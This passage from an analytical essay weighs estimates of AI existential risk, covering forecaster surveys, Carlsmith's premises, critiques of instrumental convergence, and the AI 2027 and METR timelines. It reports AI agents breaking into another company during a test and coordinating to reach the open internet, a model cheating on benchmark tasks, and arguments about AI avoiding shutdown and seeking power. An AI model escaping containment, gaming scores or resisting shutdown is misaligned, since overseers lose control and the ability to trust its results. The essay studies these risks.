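The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article adds that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. The incident is closer than any argument to what the sceptics asked for, though breaking into a company is different from resisting shutdown. Asking the same 22 people again would be useful.

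The two groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics a 30 percent chance, that at least one of several terrible outcomes would happen within the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

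These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. These resemble the rival reference classes of past inventions and successor species, so more hours of discussion about AI might not have helped. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics' distrust of such arguments is an undercutting reason, so it could lower their estimate only to their fallback, the estimate they would hold without those arguments. Their very low figure depends on the assumption of slow change, which needs its own defence.

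The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between 20 and 0.12 percent is weak evidence of how widely experts' opinions vary. Their opinions may also depend on one another, since one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds.

### What surveys of researchers found

Surveys reach many more people than forecasting tournaments but provide much less information about each of them. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the researchers gave a median chance of 10 percent, and a mean of 18.3 percent, that AI would cause human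 extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question covers more than extinction and has no deadline, so the answers should be higher than estimates of extinction by 2100.

The median doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent about a year later. But people tend to answer in round numbers, so a few respondents moving from 5 to 10 percent can double the median. In the new survey, 51 percent of respondents, across three versions of the question, gave at least 10 percent; if 49 percent had, the median would have been lower. The mean, which a few such changes would barely affect, rose by only about two percentage points.

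The wording of the question affected the answers here too. The researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098 as the year for a 50% chance. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task would need another 56 years to do every job. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey are not sure what explains the difference.

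Of the nearly 20,000 people invited to take the survey, about 10 percent replied. If 51 percent of those who replied gave at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, they make up about 5 percent of everyone invited. Depending on what the others think, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent, though it is probably not near either end. Katja Grace, who led the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led critics to underrate its methods. The sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues used to find participants.

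Some groups are much more strongly self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40 and 60 percent when an audience at Harvard University was asked a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before the event. People who go to an evening event about AI risk are presumably more worried than most, but the slightly different question and advances in AI since 2023 may also have affected the result.

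Surveys also use different definitions of catastrophe. MIT researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three anonymous rounds in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cost that much, so someone could agree with these estimates and still put the chance of extinction at one in a million.

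Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always turn off, while others expected advanced systems to act as agents and develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Yet 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many knew little about AI safety research. For example, 63 percent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on.

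Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion, and it could also arise because people who find the subject implausible don't read about it. Participants also read a short article, which was either a warning about technology or a news story that did not mention extinction. The warnings had no clear effect. The sceptics in the institute's collaboration are stronger evidence against Field's suggestion, since they studied the arguments for a median of 80 hours and hardly changed their views.

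The institute now also runs a standing panel of experts to compare their forecasts with events as they happen. In spring 2026 it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10 percent of the world's population. According to Insider.gr, Bloomberg concluded from this work that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high. On most questions, the panel expected faster progress than the public did, but much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

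The most recent surveys are small or ask different questions. In the first nine days of October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that 30 percent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in what may be the same survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

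### The case against using these numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on any of these figures. They begin with how people normally justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have never recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but they can estimate the chance of one from the frequency of small strikes and the physics of large ones. For AI, they argue, there are no similar past cases and no theory that connects technical progress to a loss of control. The industrial revolution and the extinction of other animals are too different from AI to yield a number.

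Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One person thought an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, and wipe out humanity by accident. The upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates was at least 100 times the lower quartile of the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

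They also argue from legitimacy, holding that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government forbids a company to publish an AI model for anyone to use, it owes the company and the public an explanation, which a forecaster's hunch does not provide. In Lohn's terms, they want such restrictions to depend on Belief, not Plausibility. They don't object to forecasts of AI's performance or economic effects, which people can check.

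### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator

People often trust forecasters who cannot explain their forecasts but have usually been right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record would not show whether someone exaggerates rare risks, because standard scoring rules hardly penalise such exaggeration. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

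Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1 percent. A forecaster who says 0.1 percent will have an average Brier score of about 0.00100, and one who says 1 percent will have about 0.00108. The second forecaster overstates the risk tenfold but scores only 0.00008 worse, a difference that a little luck on other questions would hide.

To find out how many forecasts it would take to see the difference, they imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent. Each forecasts a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Let ε be G's minimum, 0.01. G goes wrong only on events less likely than that, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events, F's average advantage is roughly ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all the events, it is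 much smaller:

log score: ε × ε = ε², or about 1 in 10,000

Brier score: ε × ε² = ε³, or about 1 in a million

Luck also affects the scores. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the average of N scores typically differs from its expected value by about √(0.1/N). F will reliably score better only when this difference is much smaller than F's advantage. N therefore has to be around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, under the log score, and around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier score.

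These enormous numbers depend on F and G forecasting different events. Most of the luck then comes from the 99 percent of events on which neither makes a mistake, because one of them may get easier questions. If they answered the same questions, their scores on those events would be identical and the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either score, and only about 1,000 of them would need to be about events less than 1 percent likely.

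That is still far more questions than anyone can ask about AI. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, most of them still unresolved. To identify a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in 10,000, the organisers would need about 100,000 questions about events even rarer than that. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right in practice that nobody can check how well forecasters estimate the probability of extinction, though their figures of a hundred million and a trillion overstate the difficulty.

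They also argue that the log score encourages high estimates. A forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so someone who is unsure should report a figure near the top of their range. But this is not really a bias, because someone who thinks that 1 percent and one in a million are equally likely to be the right figure should report the average of the two, about 0.5 percent.

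### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Molly Hickman, who worked on both of the institute's projects before moving to the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people cannot avoid forecasting. Anyone who calls a risk "negligible" has made a forecast, but a vague one that readers will interpret differently. She imagines one person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 percent. Both consider an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first thinks the attack is 1 percent likely and would raise their estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand if it happened. The second thinks it is 80 percent likely and would go up only to 10.2 percent.

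The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of moving to one in a thousand means their estimate should already be at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the figure they started with. This supports Hickman's point, because nobody could have found the mistake if the first person had only said "negligible". Finding the mistake does not show that either person's corrected number would be accurate.

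She also defends forecasts of events that seem unique. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February 2022, two days after a commentator wrote that Russia would not invade, they had reached 70 percent. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good example of people using evidence well without a formula, but they knew that Russia had invaded its neighbours before and had satellite photographs of its troops gathering, while forecasters of extinction have much less evidence.

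Other readers objected that unreliable forecasts undermine confidence that the risk is low as much as confidence that it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how they know what would increase it. A government that doesn't know the risk should also ask whether its policies would be adequate if the risk were high.

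This objection succeeds against any claim that the risk is low, because Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to distrust estimates of the risk rather than evidence that it is low. It does less damage to their argument about legitimacy. They say they examine only reasons why estimates might be too high, since the people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. Someone could accept that argument and still think a 5 percent chance of disaster is a reasonable estimate.

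But a government can justify a restriction without a reliable probability. American regulators kept regulating reactors after they withdrew their trust in Rasmussen's overall risk estimate, and they could still point to particular ways a reactor might fail. A government could likewise require safety tests because a company's models had broken out of a test environment, which people could verify. A forecast of 3 percent adds little to such an explanation. A ban on all further development would sacrifice much more, so it needs a correspondingly stronger justification.

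### Whether near-term accuracy says anything about extinction

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models, and to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

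| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are not independent, because language models improving faster than expected would explain all of them. If they were independent, they would together be about 65 times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by a factor of less than four. On other subjects, the experts did no better than the superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, for example, and they were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions.

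A rule that predicted no change did at least as well as the typical participant. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The same rule would predict that humanity will never go extinct. Because nobody would be alive to see that prediction fail, the rule's success is not evidence about the risk of extinction.

The most direct test compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. With only 38 answers, the test could have missed a weak relationship. But it doesn't support preferring the superforecasters' 0.38 percent because they have better records, or the experts' 3 percent because they did better on AI.

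Near-term accuracy is relevant to one part of the disagreement, which is how soon AI will far exceed human abilities. Suppose a sceptic gives this a 20 percent chance of happening by 2050, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 percent if it does and 0.02 percent if it doesn't. Their overall probability is about 0.12 percent. If the surprises of recent years persuade them to raise the 20 percent to 60, the overall probability rises to about 0.31 percent. Even if they became certain it would happen by 2050, the overall probability would reach only 0.5 percent. To approach the concerned group's 20 percent, they would also have to change their minds about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them, and the benchmark results provide very little evidence about either.

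Many more of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he does say so, the experts will have another good reason to claim that they better understood how fast AI was advancing, but the two groups could still disagree about extinction almost as much as they do now.

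## Models of advanced AI risk and what their critics found

A forecaster's percentage does not show how a catastrophe would happen, so nobody else can check the steps. In May 2023, Tyler Cowen said on EconTalk, a podcast hosted by the economist Russ Roberts, that he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, quotes him as saying that after 20 years of discussion "there isn't a single model done." He said that people who worry about epidemics or climate change publish models, and that others can examine the assumptions and test the results against data. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) shares the episode description, which says that people worried about AI "need to make a more convincing case".

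He had also asked for a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with a formal model showing that the risk is fairly high. According to the forum post *Where's the foom?* ("foom" is slang for an AI's sudden self-improvement), people replied with three papers, including Carlsmith's report on AI systems that seek power. None was a formal model in a leading science journal.

### The models people offered

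One respondent wrote a small simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human wishes, then quickly become less aligned once they can deceive people faster than people can catch them. He sent it to Cowen, who reportedly agreed that it was cool but not evidence.

*A basic economics style model of AI existential risk* uses the kind of mathematics Cowen knows best. It describes an economy in which traders exchange the goods they start with and produce nothing. One trader is a superintelligent AI, which can kill the others before trading begins and take their goods. The author sketches a proof that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI does this, and that no other equilibrium leaves the AI better off.

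The author admits that adding this option feels "almost like cheating". The AI cares only about its own goods and can kill everyone without giving anything up, including anything that living people might have made. One reader suggested letting people produce things, since the AI might then gain more by trading with them. The model still helps identify which assumption a sceptic rejects. Some people doubt that an AI could kill everyone, and others doubt that companies would build one with such goals. The model does not estimate how likely either is.

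The economist Charles Jones has also published formal models of AI and extinction, but he takes the risk as an input and calculates how much of it would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption about how people value extra consumption, large enough gains could justify a one in three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls more quickly as people get richer, the acceptable risk is much lower. Jones says the answer depends on quantities nobody can measure precisely.

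### Whether the lack of a model is a reason for doubt

Other people told Cowen that no such model could be tested. One imagined somebody ten million years ago asking for a mathematical model, checked against data, of how the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, and no trend in sloth deaths would have given any warning. Another thought modelling AI catastrophe at this stage would be "pretense of knowledge", a phrase used against economists by Hayek, whom Cowen likes to cite.

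A commenter on *Where's the foom?* argued that physicists could use physics to calculate whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but there is no general science of intelligence in which to do the same for AI. The post's author replied that the physicists did not need a theory of the bomb's effects on society before they could study whether nitrogen in the air would ignite, so people should be able to model some central step of an AI catastrophe. That seems right, since there are good equations for what nuclear weapons do even though nobody has one for whether a government will decide to build them.

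Whether the missing model should lower anyone's estimate depends on how likely people would have been to produce one if the danger were real. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent probability of catastrophe. They think the chance of a well-tested model existing by 2023 was 80 percent if the danger is real and 10 percent if it is a false alarm. The absence of a model should then lower their estimate to about 2.4 percent. But if the tools for building such a model do not exist, those chances might be 10 and 2 percent, and the estimate should fall only to 9.3 percent. The absence of a formal model is therefore weak evidence of safety. Cowen's request for explicit assumptions is still reasonable, because people can't find the mistakes in an argument that nobody has written down.

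### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, stated his premises and assigned each a probability. The table shows the probability of each premise, assuming all earlier premises are true, and the running product.

| By 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 65% |
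| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The systems in the opening premise outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith bases his 65 percent on his own and colleagues' forecasts of AI progress. He thinks companies will probably want such systems because so many tasks seem to need planning, but he sees a 20 percent chance that collections of specialised tools will do the work instead.

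He puts the probability that safe systems will be difficult to build at 40 percent because he sees considerations on both sides. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they can measure, so they don't directly control what the system ends up aiming for. But a system is safe, in his sense, as long as it doesn't seek power in the situations it actually meets, and developers might achieve that by penalising power-seeking during training and limiting what the system can do afterwards.

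"Great damage" means more than a trillion dollars' worth. After causing that much damage, a system would still have to defeat human opposition. It might need computing power, money and secrecy, and people would have other AI systems to help them. Carlsmith also expects weaker systems to misbehave first, which would warn people, but he doubts that warnings would be enough. If developers punish a system for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they cannot detect, and governments have not solved climate change despite decades of warnings from scientists.

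Carlsmith calls the resulting 5 percent "highly-unstable". He worries that his report describes one very specific way the future could go, and that most people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already share his concern. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 percent, but he does not seem to have published new figures for the premises, so readers cannot tell which of them he changed his mind about.

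Carlsmith also published reviews of the report by 12 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and a software engineer. Their estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.00002 percent, or one in five million, to more than 77 percent. Dividing the argument into premises did not produce agreement, but it showed where the reviewers disagreed, which a single percentage could not have done.

### Multiplying many premises

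Nate Soares, who gave the highest estimate, objected to multiplying the premises' probabilities at all. He had in mind what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a person makes an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination, roughly a 2 percent chance of doing so. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and given him about a 50 percent chance at each.

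One unlikely event doesn't prove that 2 percent was wrong. But a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chances at later stages should be higher. If Silver had given the stages 50, 70, 80, 85, 90 and 95 percent, the product would have been about 20 percent. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, so they may set the later probabilities too low.

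People who estimate a risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 80 percent can give a six-step event at most a 26 percent chance, and a ten-step event at most 11 percent. They could make the same event look likely by listing what must go right to prevent it. If safety needs five things to go well, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 33 percent. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report made a similar complaint, that it starts from safety and asks what would have to go wrong, when lasting safety may itself be hard to reach.

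Carlsmith had discussed these problems in the report and added an appendix with fewer premises. He also accepts that his product is a minimum, because AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false. For example, someone without a strong incentive might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. The fallback probability in the earlier formula covers these cases. But using fewer premises can also mislead, because "AI will escape control" can sound like one step when it is really five. A good check is to estimate the total both directly and from the separate steps, and look for the reason if the answers differ.

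### Weak links in the chain

Assigning a probability to a premise can also hide a bad argument for it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad, who had given the lowest of the 12 reviewers' estimates, thinks this has happened with the premises about how hard safe systems are to build and whether unsafe ones will seek power. Both premises rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that different AI systems would share an aim, in this case power.

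Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would be useful for many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on a stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He thinks people have mostly defended the claim that power is useful and assumed the other two.

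Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to do better with a set of theorems published in 2021. They studied simple mathematical worlds in which an agent moves between states and values some more than others. Most ways of shuffling the values among the states favour keeping options open. Because shutdown closes options, they inferred that most agents would tend to avoid being shut down.

Thorstad replies that counting arrangements shows little about which values a trained system will have. Someone who meets an old woman at a road crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of the four options are terrible, but that doesn't give an ordinary person a 75 percent chance of choosing one. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it harmlessly counts sheep. By the same method of counting,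 most agents would choose Dreamland. If that is right, developers could remove the danger by teaching AI about Dreamland. If a clever agent would treat Dreamland as another kind of shutdown, counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

This is a strong objection to the theorems, but Thorstad's reply to the informal arguments is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a system that can explain why an action is wrong may still do it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained what was wrong with hacking. Carlsmith's premise also requires only that some deployed systems seek power, so it could be true even if a wide range of agents would not.

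Someone mostly persuaded by Thorstad might lower the probability of Carlsmith's premise about difficulty from 40 to 10 percent and of his premise about power-seeking from 65 to 20 percent. The product of Carlsmith's probabilities would then fall from 5.1 to 0.4 percent. The reason for lowering it would be an undercutting one, and they would still have to add the chance of catastrophes that do not follow Carlsmith's chain.

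### Averaging over uncertain inputs

Carlsmith multiplied one probability for each step, but people are unsure what those probabilities should be. Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, asked whether this uncertainty changes the result. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. He adapted his six questions from Carlsmith's steps, taking the invention of advanced AI as given. The average answers were 97, 73, 63, 85, 57 and 87 percent, which multiply to 18.7 percent.

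He then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each one, a computer picked one person's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method to study why people have never seen signs of alien civilisations. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3 percent, and about 5 percent had a risk of 50 percent or more.

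A single low answer causes most of the low results. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to about 1.3 percent, and a final answer of 100 percent leaves that product unchanged. Bates's headline estimate of 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of the results from the simulated worlds. This mean is calculated by multiplying the results together and taking a root, so very small results lower it a lot. He puts the simple average at perhaps 15 percent.

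The choice of mean therefore accounts for nearly all the difference. If the inputs are independent, the simple mean of their product equals the product of their simple means, so allowing for uncertainty spreads out the results without changing their simple mean.

Suppose a government finds two theories about AI equally credible. Under one, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, and under the other, 20 percent. The simple mean is about 10 percent, and the geometric mean is √(0.001 × 0.2), or 1.4 percent. Imagine 1,000 governments in this position, with each theory true for half of them. On average, the 500 with the small risk would suffer 0.5 catastrophes and the 500 with the large risk would suffer 100. The total is 100.5 in 1,000, or about 10 percent, which matches the simple mean.

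The government should use the 10 percent, which is the same kind of weighted average that combined the model's own probability with the fallback. If the government could remove the danger for 3 percent of the value of what the catastrophe would destroy, it ought to pay, but it would decline if it used the geometric mean.

A geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are several people's noisy guesses at one quantity. Lohn's logarithmic pooling is similar, and forecasters often pool odds this way so that one careless high guess has less influence. But Bates describes his results as worlds we might be living in, and the average over possible worlds is the simple mean. He concedes that people could dispute whether 1.6 percent gives fair betting odds, and says he cares more about the spread.

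The spread is useful to know. If half the probability is on worlds with little risk and a small part is on worlds with severe risk, it is worth a great deal of effort to find out which kind we live in. In the survey, the answers that best separated safe worlds from dangerous ones were about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI.

Bates acknowledges that his method breaks down if the steps are correlated. Suppose two steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 20 or 80 percent. The simple mean of their product is 25 percent if they vary independently, but 34 percent if they are always both low or both high. Combining one person's answer on alignment with another's on containment removes any such correlation, so it probably makes very dangerous worlds look rarer than the respondents thought they were.

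### AI 2027 and its timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. A fictional American company builds an AI in March 2027 that can do everything its best programmers can. The company uses copies of it to speed up its own research and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China and its AI kills everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its AI.

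The authors published a timelines model with the story to support the story's date for an AI that could replace the best programmers. One version starts from the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon of one hour at 50 percent means that the AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. This version's forecast depends on how long the horizon must be before AI could replace the programmers, how quickly it is doubling, and how much AI will speed up AI research before then.

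In one version of the model, which was given substantial weight, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 months, then 3.65, and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings would take 45 months in total, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years.

titotal attacked this in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He argued that the authors had given little reason for choosing the curve, that it fitted METR's past measurements badly, and that it made the starting point almost irrelevant. A calculation shows how little the starting point matters. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, the curve reaches a month of full-time work in about 28 months. Starting from 15 seconds, it takes about 36 months. An AI with a sixtieth of the ability would arrive only eight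 months later, whereas with a constant doubling time it would be more than two years behind. titotal also found that a curve the authors had circulated publicly did not come from their model.

Lifland replied for the authors. He conceded several errors, including the misleading graph, and corrected parts of the model, which moved its dates later. He defended faster-than-exponential growth by arguing that an AI able to do everything people can do, however long it takes them, would have no finite horizon, so at some point the doublings must speed up. That is a reason to expect some acceleration eventually, but it does not support a rate of 10 percent per doubling or a start date of now. He also said the authors' forecasts rested on their judgement about many things outside the model.

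Cowen called titotal's critique excellent and thought the scenario's authors should have sent their work to a journal. A defender of the scenario found this odd, since titotal had done a reviewer's job in public. But anonymous reviewers might have caught the errors before publication, and many people who read the scenario will never see the critique. Pages of technical appendices probably also made the scenario's dates look better supported than they were.

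### What the critique did to the forecast

titotal's critique was an undercutting reason, so its effect on a reader's forecast depended on what else the reader had to go on. Suppose a reader trusted the model at 60 percent, the model gave a 50 percent chance of an AI that could replace programmers by the end of 2028, and the reader would otherwise have said 15 percent. The overall probability was 36 percent. If the critique reduced the reader's trust to 10 percent, the probability fell to 18.5 percent. The critique contained no evidence that progress would be slow, so it could not take the reader below 15 percent.

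A new model replaced the old one in December 2025. It put the full automation of coding several years later, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Readers who had planned around 2027 had good reason to be annoyed, although Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028 when the story appeared.

The authors also compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They judged that progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later said it was "more like 75%". In the scenario, superintelligence arrives about 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace this would take 49 months, until May 2029, and at 75 percent, 43 months, until November 2028. These dates are rough, because the scenario's progress speeds up towards the end and the authors were judging their own predictions.

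A fairly good forecast for 2025 is very little evidence about whether titotal was wrong about the equations. In the first year, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months multiplies the time horizon by 6.3, and the forecast's accelerating curve multiplies it by 7.7. Nobody could tell those apart with METR's measurements. After three years, the figures are 256 and about 40,000. Judging whether the accelerating curve is right will require later data or some other evidence.

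### METR's task-length trend

Many forecasts of AI progress now start from METR's time horizons, so errors in them spread widely. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. It put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Reaching a month of full-time work from there would take about five doublings, which is about 15 months at the faster rate and 32 at the slower one. The choice of starting year alone therefore moves the date by almost a year and a half.

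METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. The correction is small, because at the faster rate, a doubling every 89 days, AI progress makes up a 20 percent difference in about a month. Later estimates of the doubling time are roughly 40 to 50 percent longer than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for METR's stricter measure, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used 4 to 4.5 months.

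A bigger problem is that METR's test can no longer reliably measure the best models. By May 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because its suite had too few tasks that long. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. With a doubling time of four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR considered neither figure robust.

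Even an accurate time horizon covers mostly software tasks with clear scoring. An AI with a horizon of a month might still be poor at work whose success is hard to judge quickly, such as choosing which research to do. A forecaster who extrapolates from the trend to superintelligence has to assume that this gap is small or that AI will close it as quickly as time horizons are growing.

### From fast progress to catastrophe

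The timelines model behind *AI 2027* forecasts dates, not whether AI will kill people. The ending in which the AI kills everyone depends on further claims about what such systems would want and whether people could stop them. *AI 2027* supports those claims with written arguments, so titotal's critique of the timelines model does not affect the case for them, and the 65 or 75 percent figure for pace is not evidence for them.

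In Carlsmith's chain, fast progress bears most directly on the premise that people can build such systems by 2070. Someone who became certain of that premise would raise the product from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. Speed could also affect the later premises by leaving less time to learn from the misbehaviour of weaker systems before stronger ones arrived, though a delay of five years would help only if people used the time well. Carlsmith thinks the risk could be serious even if progress were gradual.

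GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is more relevant to those later premises than its time horizon is. The cheating is a small example of a system pursuing a score instead of what its developers wanted, and this problem makes Carlsmith doubt that safe systems will be easy to build. Thorstad could fairly object that such cheating is far from seeking power over people.

Cowen now accepts that progress may be very fast. According to the Cato Institute's *AI must we act now*, he is among hundreds who signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, possibly bringing great wealth and large-scale job losses. The statement is about economics, and someone can sign it without being convinced that AI will kill everyone.

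## How AI developers act on risks they cannot confirm or exclude

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone settles arguments like Carlsmith's. Their own tests often leave open whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers. Some companies now take precautions against abilities they have not shown a model to have. They can do this without believing the model is dangerous, as Tom planned for a flood he did not expect, but they still have to decide how much evidence they should require before acting.

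### How much evidence to demand

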